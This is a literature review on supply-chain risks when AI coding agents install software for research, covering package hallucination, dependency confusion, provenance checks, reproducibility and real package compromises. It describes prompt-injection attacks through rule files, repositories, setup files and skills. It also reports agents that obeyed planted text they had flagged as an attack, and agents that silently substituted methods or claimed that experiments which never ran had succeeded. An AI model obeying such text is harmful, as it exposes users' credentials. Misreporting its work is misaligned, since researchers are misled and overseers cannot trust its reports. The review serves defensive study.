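So far, few people have registered invented package names. Of the 2,282 in Churilov's study, people registered 25 within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which PyPI or npm had once hosted malware.

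The rates depend on how a study counts. When Churilov rechecked every name against the live indexes in November 2026, each model's rate fell by about a fifth. The largest correction removed names that were correct in an import statement but differed from the package's name, such as sklearn for scikit-learn.

Small models still invent packages much more often than larger ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that they invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Adding retrieved reference text to the prompt cut this to 11.5%. A site that runs a small model locally to protect its data may therefore face a higher risk from invented packages.

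### Invented names in agents

Churilov and Spracklen et al. tested single answers, but an agent has more chances to correct itself. If it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, it gets an error and can look for another. The danger is that someone has already registered the invented name, so the install succeeds and the agent gets no error.

An attacker can also make package hallucination more likely. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) planted instructions in a project's guidance file for Claude Code. The tasks used the standard data-analysis libraries pandas, NumPy, SciPy, Matplotlib and seaborn. The attack succeeded in 60% to 94% of cases on one of the study's two measures and 26% to 70% on the other, depending on the library and where the instructions appeared in the file. No position in the file was consistently safest.

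In three cases, the agent identified the planted text as an attack and followed it anyway. Another agent used NumPy instead of the missing package.

Models can get the name of a repository wrong too. In the running example, the paper might mention its code without linking to it, leaving the agent to guess the address. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested what happens when an attacker already controls the repository at such an address. The attack worked on all six coding assistants tested, including Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot Chat. After cloning the repository, the assistants treated its files like any other project's code, and none refused to run them because of their contents. Some of the planted text was crude enough for a simple scanner to detect, but one version was a realistic README with a section on safe testing.

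### Setup instructions that lead to the wrong package

An agent that finds a package's name in a README doesn't have to guess it, but does rely on whoever wrote the README. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) studies an attacker who can change only a project's setup files, such as its README, requirements file or Makefile. The attacker uses them to send the agent to the wrong package, the wrong package index or a version with a known security flaw. The project's code contains nothing malicious.

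Bagmar and Saraf built twelve attack scenarios around small, working Python projects. In June 2026, they gave the projects to agents and asked them to read the files, create a separate Python environment, install the dependencies and check that the main module imported. The request did not mention security.

They tested nine combinations of harness and model. Claude Code ran Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GitHub's Copilot CLI ran Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Codex ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini. The ninth combination was Cursor on its Auto setting, which chooses a model for each request, so its results can't be attributed to any one model.

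The score depended mainly on the state of the environment after each run. A program checked which packages and versions were in the environment and which index they came from. It also checked whether the agent had flagged the threat, because an installation that fails for some other reason can also leave the environment clean. The agent got credit only if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing, because a malicious package can run code as soon as the install begins.

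### Wrong names

Attackers have long registered misspelled versions of popular package names in case someone mistypes them, a trick called typosquatting. Across four scenarios with 40 misspelled names, agents caught the problem in 989 of 1,080 runs, including every run in which the misspelling was in the project's manifest.

Nobody had registered the misspelled package names, so Bagmar and Saraf counted each attempt to install one as a failure. Most failures involved names that look like a reasonable alternative spelling. For example, pip treats azure_core and azure-core as the same name, but azurecore as a different one. Agents tried to install names of this kind in 53 of 270 runs, and Cursor accounted for 28 of the 53. Another 36 failures came from a scenario in which the README gave an innocent explanation for the misspelled name.

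They also tested whether agents would invent a package name when the setup files gave none. The project imported Celery, a popular Python library, and all seven models identified the right package in every run. This was an easy case because the package and the module have the same name.

One scenario resembled the import error in the running example. The project's code produced an error message recommending a package that appeared in neither the manifest nor the README. Every agent refused to install it in every run. But in LogJack, several models ran commands planted in logs. Bagmar and Saraf's error message was easier to recognize as false because the repository already contained the supposedly missing module, and some agents gave that as a reason for refusing.

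### Wrong sources

Dependency confusion exploits the way a package manager chooses between indexes. In the original form, which Alex Birsan disclosed in 2021, an attacker publishes a public package under the same name as a company's private one. Bagmar and Saraf's version works the other way round, with a private index offering a false copy of a public package:

1. The project needs a private package called httpclient. Its README says to install it from an extra index, in the same command as pytest, a common testing tool, and several other public packages.
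2. pip looks for every package in the command on both PyPI and the extra index.
3. The attacker controls the extra index and has put a false pytest there, numbered 99.0.0.
4. pip prefers the highest version it can find, so it installs the attacker's pytest instead of the real one.

The README names the right packages, and the agent has a good reason to use the extra index. A lockfile with hashes for the genuine packages would stop this attack, because the fake pytest's hash would not match. A lockfile would not help if someone had created it using the extra index.

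The table shows how often each configuration caught one kind of name attack, four kinds of source attack and a vulnerable version. The local index ran on the agent's own machine, and the outside index had a temporary public web address.

| Harness and model | Alternative spelling (of 30) | Dependency confusion (of 10) | Local index (of 10) | Outside index (of 10) | Index hidden in requirements file (of 10) | Vulnerable version (of 30) |
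|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
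| Cursor, Auto | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bagmar and Saraf overstate these results when they say that agents miss source attacks "almost everywhere". Five of the nine configurations caught dependency confusion in every run, and three caught the outside index in every run. The phrase fits the local index and the hidden index better, since only Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught those reliably.

All five configurations that caught dependency confusion used Claude models. But the Claude models ran only in Claude Code and Copilot, and the GPT models ran only in Codex, so the difference could come from the models or from the harnesses. A good score also may not mean that the agent recognised the attack. Bagmar and Saraf report that models that split the install into separate commands did so to avoid version conflicts, not out of suspicion.

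The hidden index would be a particular problem for a researcher who approves each command. A requirements file can contain a line that adds a package index, which pip will then use, but the researcher sees only a routine request to install the packages in requirements.txt.

Agents can't refuse every extra package index, because many legitimate projects need one. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, keeps versions for particular graphics cards on its own index. Bagmar and Saraf found that index's address in more than 10,000 requirements files on GitHub. They also ran agents on harmless projects and saw no false warnings, but they describe that check as narrow, so it is weak evidence of how often a more suspicious agent would block legitimate research software.

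### Vulnerable versions

Ten requirements files listed an old version of a popular package with a known security flaw. In 30 runs each, none of the nine configurations refused to install the package or gave a warning first. Opus 4.8 named the flaw after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with Copilot. The other models never mentioned it. They seem to know about such flaws but not to look for them during setup, since telling Sonnet 4.6 to check versions raised its score from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10 in a smaller test on one package.

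Installing the old version may not be a mistake when the task is to reproduce a published analysis, because the original analysis may have used exactly that version and a newer one could change the result. The flaw may also be irrelevant to the task, as when a web library mishandles hostile requests but the analysis serves no web pages. Ideally, the agent would tell the researcher about the flaw and then install the version the paper used, in a sandbox if necessary. No configuration did this, but a low score here doesn't indicate the same kind of failure as installing an attacker's package.

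### The same model in two harnesses

Bagmar and Saraf also ran the same model on identical project files in two harnesses. One of the attacks below uses a Makefile, a file of build commands, to quietly direct pip to the attacker's package index.

| Model and attack | Caught with Claude Code | Caught with Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, local index | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, outside index | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
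| Sonnet 4.6, redirect in a Makefile | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These differences are much too large to be due to chance, and they go in both directions, so neither harness is safer overall. Testing a model in one harness is a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

The reasons are less certain. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that Claude Code lets the model reason before a command runs, while Copilot's built-in instructions lead it to treat outside addresses with caution. But switching harnesses changes the instructions, the tools and the way commands run, and the experiment did not vary these separately. No one was present to approve commands in any run, so the results also don't show what human approval would add.

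Another weakness of the first comparison is that an agent could reasonably take the local index for a developer's own copy of PyPI, which is why Bagmar and Saraf left it out of a separate test. When Opus 4.8 refused to use the index, it was usually because of what it found in the package rather than the index's address. It had downloaded the package without installing it, opened it, and found code that searched for passwords and access keys and sent them elsewhere. In a run where Sonnet 4.6 missed the attack, it never opened the package and reported that setup was complete.

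### Whether agents check where software came from

Instead of looking for signs of an attack, an agent could look for evidence that software is genuine. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether agents use four kinds of published evidence, or provenance signals:

- a **signature** on a release, which lets anyone with the project's public key confirm who produced the file;
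- a **build attestation**, a signed record of the source code and build system that produced it;
- a **software bill of materials (SBOM)**, which lists the components inside;
- a **channel declaration**, which states which websites and accounts speak for the project.

Few research projects publish any of these signals, so Shan added them to copies of six real projects. The projects, three from high-performance computing and three from quantum computing, included mpi4py, which lets Python programs run across many machines, and QuTiP, a quantum simulator. Shan made nine copies of each. One was unchanged, four had one signal each, and one had all four. Two had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, as a forged release might. The last had contradictory metadata, copied from real conflicts in research software.

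An agent received one copy in an isolated container and was asked to install it. Logs recorded which files it opened and which commands it ran, so the results don't depend on what the agent said it had done. Shan preregistered the design and ran 1,920 trials on three models between 30 August and 3 September 2026. In a smaller supplement, Shan tested three more capable models on the unchanged copies and those with all four signals.

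| Model | Trials | Opened a signal before deciding whether to install | Ran a command to verify one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, run locally | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 (supplement) | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Agents opened a signal in 9 of the 1,920 main trials (0.5%). They never checked whether a signature or attestation was valid, so they could not tell a genuine one from a forgery. None of the 192 main trials using the copy with all four signals was counted as including a check.

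The local model ran nearly two-thirds of the trials, so it heavily influences the overall figure. It typically finished in two steps and hardly looked around the project. Sonnet 5 explored for longer and opened a signal in 2.5% of its trials, which is still rare. All nine cases came from two of the six projects, mostly from faasm, which lacks the usual Python package files. This unusual layout may have led the agent to read more of the repository.

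Shan also compared a harness that ran commands directly with one that asked for approval first. Agents opened a signal in 6 of 960 trials with the first and 3 of 960 with the second, so the approval step did not make them more careful. A script approved all 4,498 requests automatically, so the comparison doesn't show whether a researcher would have refused any of them.

The exact rates are uncertain for several reasons. The container had no network connection, so pip could not download missing dependencies, and 1,214 of the 1,779 trials in which the agent ran an install command ended in a failed installation. With a network connection, an agent could also have downloaded verification software or checked a public record of signatures. Sonnet 5 reached the step limit or produced unreadable output in 156 of its 360 trials.

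The task gave agents little reason to be suspicious, because the user had handed them a folder and asked them to install its contents. An agent might reasonably assume that the user had already decided to trust those contents. An agent that chooses a package from PyPI, as in the running example, has to make more of that decision itself.

The supplement is too small to show that the strongest models never check. The Fable 5 trials ended after 50 of the planned 72 because Shan reached a spending limit. Those 50 trials produced no positive result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Neither Shan nor Bagmar and Saraf tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later.

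Even so, the result matters for projects deciding whether to sign their releases, because a signature can protect an agent's user only if something verifies it. Shan concludes that the harness should verify signatures before each installation instead of leaving this to the model. Later studies test pre-install checks directly.

### Reusing other people's code

Researchers often adapt an existing project instead of installing a finished package, and agents can too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would notice malicious code in a project they were about to reuse. They made 371 altered samples by inserting malicious code into eight popular, general-purpose GitHub projects. A program converted each repository into one long text, and the agent had to turn the project into a tool for later use.

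| Model | Refused to make the tool |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.70% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.85% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.28% |

GPT-4o refused once in 371 cases, and the best model refused only 27 times. When the researchers told the agent to assess the project's safety and refuse if it found a problem, the refusal rate rose to 69.0% for Qwen3 235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests the models could recognise much of the malicious code when told to check for it. These rates cover only altered projects, so they don't measure how many clean projects an agent would reject under the same instruction.

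The agents had to find a short malicious passage in the text of an entire repository, which is hard for people too. The agents never ran the code, and only a refusal counted as a success. On a cluster, an agent might instead remove the suspicious part or run the project in a sandbox.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 experiment partly updates the evidence with newer models, which ran malicious setup and test files.

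Shao and colleagues also studied tools that agents write for themselves. In each of 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the program it wrote. It then got a similar task in which the input might be dangerous, such as an archive designed to place files outside the intended folder. A language-model judge found that agents did an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely across eight models. Sometimes the saved program had a flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound program without the necessary checks.

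This could easily happen in a research group that keeps useful scripts. A script that an agent wrote for the group's own data may rely on assumptions that are unsafe for files from strangers, even though nobody has tampered with it. Its presence in the group's folder also makes it look trustworthy.

### Poisoned agent skills

A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows to do a particular kind of task. A skill for genome analysis, for instance, might list which programs to install and how to run them. People share skills in public repositories much as they share packages, so a skill can carry injected instructions as well as malicious code.

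Qu and colleagues, whose 2026 results Bagmar and Saraf cite, compared two ways of attacking an agent through a skill. With strong defences in place, direct malicious instructions never succeeded. When the researchers hid the same malicious code in documentation that the agent reused, it got past the model's safety training in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases. Fujinuma and colleagues similarly found that rewording attacks in skills made them more successful against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

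A skill can be harmful without containing malicious code. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) examines skills with innocent-looking text that makes an agent more likely to invent package names, which an attacker can then register. The study counts invented packages separately from commands to install them. This distinction is useful because an invented name in an import statement usually just breaks the program, whereas an install command can fetch whatever an attacker has published under that name.

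Invented package names have already spread through skills without an attacker. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, traced a nonexistent npm package, react-codeshift, to skill files that people had copied, adapted and translated. By January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories mentioned it. Some of the skills told agents to use npx, a command that downloads a package and runs it in one step. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could and soon saw downloads of the empty package.

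Once the invented package name was in a skill file, an agent could install the package by correctly following the file's instructions, so better models would not have solved the problem in this case.

### The missing comparison with people

None of these experiments gave the same tasks to human researchers, so they can't show whether agents are more careless than the people they replace. Bagmar and Saraf argue that agents remove a safeguard, because a person who reads a command before running it may notice something odd, but they did not measure how often people notice.

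People make some of the same mistakes. Bagmar and Saraf found tdqm, a misspelling of the progress-bar package tqdm, in more than 960 requirements files on GitHub. In a 2016 experiment they cite, Nikolai Tschacher published packages with misspelled names and recorded 45,334 installations in two weeks. Agents may well be better than people at spotting misspellings, since models have seen the correct names many times. There is less reason to think people would notice a false index, especially one hidden inside a requirements file. Few researchers are likely to verify a package's signature before installing it.

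Singla and colleagues, also cited by Bagmar and Saraf, come closest to comparing agents with people directly. Across 117,062 changes to the dependencies of software projects, agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. The gap is less than one percentage point, and the study covered ordinary software development, where nobody had planted misleading instructions.

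The number of installations also matters. An agent that tries five packages to fix one import error has five chances to choose badly, while a person might stop after the first failure and ask a colleague. An experiment would capture this difference if it compared people and agents on a whole reproduction task rather than on a single installation.

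## Measurements of dependencies that nobody recorded

An agent that installs only genuine packages can still leave a result that nobody can rebuild if there is no record of what it installed. Several studies have measured the difference between the software a project lists and the software it uses.

### Three layers of dependencies

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave three coding agents the same 100 programming tasks. They asked the agents to list all dependencies with their versions and to produce a project that would be "100% reproducible" in a clean environment. The researchers then tried to run each of the 300 projects on a freshly reset machine, installing only what the agent had listed.

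They sort a project's dependencies into three layers. One of their projects, a typical machine-learning script, shows how the layers differ.

| Layer | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | Packages the agent listed | 3: scikit-learn, pandas, matplotlib |
| Working | The claimed packages, plus any that the code needs but the agent left out | 4: numpy added |
| Runtime | The working packages, plus everything they need in turn | 52 |

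The completeness gap is the number of working packages minus the number of claimed ones, here 4 − 3 = 1. The runtime multiplier is the number of runtime packages divided by the number of claimed ones, here 52 / 3, or about 17.

Only numpy was missing by mistake. The other 48 unlisted packages are ordinary transitive dependencies, which a lockfile would record. A person who wrote the same three lines would get them too. The numpy omission is easy to overlook because pip installs numpy as a dependency of pandas.

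### How many projects ran

A project counted as a success if it ran without any repair, which doesn't mean that its output was correct.

| Agent | Python (of 40) | JavaScript (of 35) | Java (of 25) | All (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.1 | 32 (80.0%) | 21 (60.0%) | 20 (80.0%) | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 (100%) | 25 (71.4%) | 7 (28.0%) | 72 |
| Codex 0.52.0 | 35 (87.5%) | 19 (54.3%) | 6 (24.0%) | 60 |

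Altogether, 205 of the 300 projects ran (68.3%). The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

Of the 95 projects that did not fully run, 50 had bugs in the code and only 10 failed because the agent had left out a package. Including omissions that did no immediate harm, 13 projects (4.3% of the total) had incomplete dependency lists. The paper also gives this share as 13%, which appears to be the count mislabeled as a percentage.

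### The 13.5-fold expansion

Vangala and colleagues' best-known figure is an average runtime multiplier of 13.5, the unweighted mean of the multipliers for Python (12.3), JavaScript (9.7) and Java (18.4). Weighting the languages by their number of projects would give about 12.9.

The larger problem is that a chart in the same paper gives much lower multipliers of 2.5 for Python, 1.0 for JavaScript and 9.5 for Java. The paper does not reconcile the two sets. The languages are also hard to compare, because the researchers recorded what Python loaded while running but read the JavaScript and Java figures from lists of installed packages.

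The figure of 13.5 therefore roughly indicates how little of the running software a manifest lists. It does not measure carelessness, because most of the expansion comes from packages depending on other packages, and the study included no human-written projects for comparison.

### What changes in a year

Suppose the agent in the running example lists three packages, and installing them brings in 40 in total. A colleague rebuilds the environment a year later. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

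| What the record fixes | First install | Rebuild a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Three package names | 40 packages | 41 packages: 12 unchanged, 27 in newer versions, 2 new |
| Three names with exact versions | 40 packages | 40 packages: 17 unchanged, 23 in newer versions |
| Everything, in a lockfile | 40 packages | The same 40, if the index still has the files |

Fixing the three listed versions provides limited help because the other 37 packages can still change. If each of the 40 packages independently had a 5% chance of resolving to a different version, the probability of an identical rebuild would be 0.95^40, or about 13%.

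Some new versions would change the analysis, though many would not. Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, collected 13 past changes to nine scientific software projects, including scikit-learn and the single-cell biology package scanpy. They ran the old and new code and reproduced the documented difference in every case. One of the changes corrected a variance calculation. They looked specifically for consequential changes, so the 13 cases show that an update can alter a result but not how often it does.

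### Versions that models write down

Vangala and colleagues counted packages but did not count versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give versions. They gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked for versions either in a requirements file (a simple manifest) or in a comment beside each import.

| Model | Packages with a version, requirements file | Packages with a version, comments |
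|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.5% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.5% | 88.4% |

Both prompts asked for a version for every package. The models mostly put versions in the comments, which pip ignores, and mostly left them out of the file that pip reads.

The versions in the comments came from the models' memory and were often unusable. Across all ten models, 11.2% of package mentions had a version that did not exist on PyPI. For example, several models gave opencv-python 4.8.0, although the real releases have a fourth number, such as 4.8.0.74. Versions also tended to be old, with a median release date 9 to 31 months before the model's training cutoff. Some old releases no longer install on newer versions of Python.

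A version the model remembered could therefore be worse than none. On a separate set of programming tests, Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.3% with versions in comments and 48.8% with a requirements file. For the requirements files, the researchers used the latest release whenever the model gave no version. When they supplied suitable versions in the prompt, the pass rate with versions in comments rose to 45.9%. But the latest release changes over time, so the requirements files that worked best at the time of the test would be poor records a year later.

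Wang and colleagues also report that 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks in the comment condition involved a version with a known vulnerability. This probably overstates the risk in everyday code, because they chose only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and counted versions they had filled in themselves as well as those the models chose.

These models gave single answers and could not install anything. An agent that has just run a job successfully has a better source than memory, because it can use the package manager to list the installed versions and save that list. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and the Claude 5 models.

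### What package lists omit

A complete list of Python packages still leaves out much of what a result depends on.

| Untracked dependency | In the reproduction task | What a useful record would contain |
|---|---|---|
| System library | A numerical library installed on the cluster | Name, version and build options |
| Cluster module | A compiler that the job script loads by name | Exact module version and the date |
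| Downloaded weights or data | A trained model that the script fetches by name | Source, version and file hash |
| Remote service | A website that converts gene names | Date, query and saved reply |
| The agent's own model | Labels the model gave to free-text survey answers | Model version, settings, prompt and saved labels |

Cluster modules are software that administrators install for everyone and users load as needed. A job script that loads a module without specifying its version gets the current default, so the same script can run with a different compiler after routine maintenance changes that default.

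Meisel and Naumov (2025), in *Reproducible HPC software deployments, simulations and workflows*, point out that different software versions and hardware-specific optimizations often change simulation output. Researchers commonly use containers, which package a program with its system libraries, to avoid some of these differences. But building the same container twice with a tool such as Docker may produce different contents, so researchers have to archive the finished image, which preserves the software but doesn't show how it was built. Meisel and Naumov instead use GNU Guix, a package manager that can rebuild the whole software stack from source, bit for bit.

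Remote services are harder to preserve because someone else runs them. A lockfile can record the software that contacts a service, but not what the service will return in the future. In Vangala and colleagues' study, 14 of the 300 projects started but needed a database or other outside service to work fully.

The agent's model is a dependency when its answers are part of the data, because others need the model to rerun the analysis. If the model only wrote an analysis script and the researcher saved it, others can rerun the analysis without the model. In *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to classify 6,966 pieces of research software by who maintains them and how users get them. Readers can check the saved labels, but they would need the same model to produce them again.

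Providers can change or retire hosted models, so Shan describes the trials that used them as reproducible in procedure but not indefinitely, unlike the trials with the local model, whose weights are fixed. With a setting like Cursor's Auto, the record never includes the model's name.

### What agents do when a dependency is missing

A missing dependency is least dangerous when it stops the job, because the researcher then knows something went wrong. An agent told to finish the job may substitute something else for the dependency. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure a methodological hallucination, meaning that the agent silently departs from the required method while the code still runs and produces plausible output.

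They examined 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine-learning methods, using Claude in an auditing system of their own. Two cases began with a dependency that did not work:

- PEGASUS is a method for summarizing text that starts from a pretrained model. The download failed, so the agent trained a model from scratch on 50,000 samples. PEGASUS then did worse than two rival methods, reversing the original paper's ranking.
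- PPO is a method for training software to control simulated robots and games. The robot simulator, MuJoCo, crashed, and none of nine planned runs finished. The report still claimed success on robot control, based on a much simpler task of balancing a pole.

Both reports would mislead a researcher. The first makes a sound method look bad, and the second presents an experiment that never ran as a successful one. Even a complete lockfile for the first run could lack any sign that the agent had used random starting weights instead of the pretrained ones.

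Yu and colleagues found at least one problem in 17 of the 30 runs. Sixteen of these involved incomplete experiments, often because of limited computing power, six involved unreported changes to the procedure, and five involved replacing or omitting a core part of the method or comparison. Some runs had several problems, and most did not begin with a missing package or file. The study therefore shows that agents sometimes substitute silently, but it does not measure how often they do so when a dependency is missing.

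The agents also had written specifications of the required datasets, comparison methods and measures, but they sometimes substituted other material. A researcher who only asks for a faithful reproduction should therefore not assume that the agent will report every change. Substitution can be acceptable if the agent reports it, as the agent in Kuznetsov and colleagues' work did when it switched climate simulations.

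### Few research projects publish provenance signals

A record of names and versions shows what ran, but checking that the files were genuine requires provenance signals from their makers, which research software rarely has. In an earlier audit of 30 projects in high-performance and quantum computing, Shan found two with signed releases, one with a build attestation and none with an SBOM.

Thirty projects from two fields are a small sample, but a larger study found a similar pattern. Hegewald and Beyer (2025), in *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, ran OpenSSF Scorecard on 3,248 repositories, most of them peer-reviewed. Scorecard is an automatic tool that rates a repository's visible security practices from 0 to 10. The average score was 3.5. Scorecard could assess signing for only 14% of repositories, and 97.4% of those scored zero, so only about a dozen received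 any credit for signing.

Kalu and colleagues found a median Scorecard rating of 2.9 for 5,937 research projects, compared with 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organisation. The median was 3.6 for research projects run by a community or foundation and 2.7 for those run by one person. Individuals maintain 28.4% of the software in the collection and research groups another 28.8%. Many projects may therefore have nobody with time to manage signing keys.

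A low Scorecard score doesn't mean that anyone has tampered with the software. Scorecard also doesn't cover practices outside the repository, so it could miss a signature on a package index. Nearly half of the software in Kalu and colleagues' collection is distributed through package indexes.

Projects can be inconsistent even about basic facts. Shan (2026), in *Does Research Software Agree with Itself?*, examined the descriptions that 117 projects publish in places such as citation files, archives and package indexes. Only 62 had at least two descriptions to compare, and 52 of those had conflicting titles, authors, versions, years or DOIs (permanent identifiers). Some conflicts are harmless, such as "mpi4py" in one place and "MPI for Python" in another. Version numbers matter more for rebuilding a result, and they agreed in only 21 of 47 comparisons. An agent trying to work out which release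 a paper used could get different answers from different files.

### One gap, two harms

An incomplete record makes a result hard to rebuild. It also makes it hard to tell whether a malicious package affected the result.

Hegewald and Beyer describe an attack on PyTorch, a machine-learning library. People who installed its nightly test version with pip on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 received a malicious package in place of Triton, one of its dependencies. The package searched their machines for sensitive information and sent it out. PyTorch's own code was unchanged, so a group that had recorded only "PyTorch" would not know which of its analyses had run alongside the malicious package.

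If the group had kept a lockfile for each result, it could search the lockfiles for the bad release in minutes. With only a manifest, it would have to find out when each installation happened and work out which versions pip would have chosen that day. It would still miss anything the agent had installed by hand. The group might end up distrusting every result from that period or none of them.

Rebuilding the environment can hide evidence of a malicious package. Package indexes usually remove a malicious release once someone reports it, so a fresh installation from a manifest that doesn't pin exact versions gets a clean one. The analysis may then reproduce the published number, even though the original run exposed the researcher's login keys.

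Kumar and colleagues tested how much an incomplete record weakens a system that tracks which research claims depend on which evidence. When someone corrects or withdraws a piece of evidence, the system marks the claims recorded as relying on it, but it misses any dependency that nobody entered. In simulated projects, deleting 5% of the recorded links left 17.2% of the invalidated claims unmarked, and deleting 10% left 24.2% unmarked. The share of missed claims exceeded the share of deleted links because a claim may need several pieces of evidence together, and one missing link can leave it unmarked. Because the projects were simulated, the percentages may not apply to a real research group.

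If a research group records the name, exact version, hash and installation date of each installed package, it can find the results that a malicious release may have affected, even after the release has disappeared from the package index. To rebuild those results, the group also needs copies of the package files.

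## Incidents and demonstrations on deployed systems

Attackers have repeatedly put malicious code into packages that researchers use, and most of these attacks did not need an agent. Confirmed cases in which planted text made an agent in real use act against its user are much rarer. Most of the evidence on that risk outside the laboratory comes from security researchers' attacks on shipped products and from planted text found on websites, in papers and in a cloud provider's error messages.

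### Packages that attackers compromised

The December 2022 attack on PyTorch's nightly version was dependency confusion in its original form, with someone putting a false copy of its dependency torchtriton on PyPI. According to PyTorch (2022), the program collected environment variables, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It sent them out through DNS queries, the lookups that turn a site's name into an address, so a filter on web traffic alone would have missed them. The program ran only when code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it lost no data. PyTorch replaced the dependency with one called pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder under that name on PyPI to prevent a repeat. The uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data (Wiz, 2022), but the people whose keys were taken could not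 check whether it had been deleted.

Two years later, attackers compromised the computer-vision library Ultralytics through the system that builds its releases. Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the library had almost 60 million downloads and that the malware was a cryptocurrency miner. On a cluster, the miner would have used up the research group's computing allocation. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first two malicious versions to a poisoned build cache and the last two to an old access token that nobody had revoked. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first version stayed online for about 12 hours. PyPI no longer carries any of the four.

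LiteLLM lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface, so research code that labels data with a hosted model may well depend on it. In March 2026, attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner in its release process, and uploaded two versions that stole credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, and *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Many downloads are automated, so these counts don't measure the number of victims.

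PyPI's figures suggest that roughly 40% to 50% of installs did not pin a version and so took the newest one. The malicious release was downloaded about 780 times a minute, compared with about 1,700 installs a minute in a normal week. The count Willison cites also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have allowed the malicious release. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline on 30 March.

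That did not prevent a second attack. In May, LiteLLM had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but did not revoke the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack from that key through three stolen GitHub tokens to a malicious release on 21 October. The release had about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach. Using a stolen key to open a tool for running agents is different from prompt injection, in which an agent obeys planted text.

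Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with misspelled names. The Ultralytics and LiteLLM attackers instead put malware into established packages, so an agent that checked the spelling and download count would have found nothing wrong. The table applies three other checks to the same releases in hindsight.

| Malicious release | Lockfile with hashes, made before the attack | Check for a valid build attestation | Refusing releases less than three days old |
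|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Stops it | PyPI had no attestations yet | Stops it for the first three days of about five |
| Ultralytics, first two versions | Stops them | Lets them through, because the project's own workflow published them | Stops them |
| Ultralytics, last two versions | Stops them | Stops them, because they had none | Stops them |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stops it | The project had not yet adopted PyPI's trusted publishing | Stops it |
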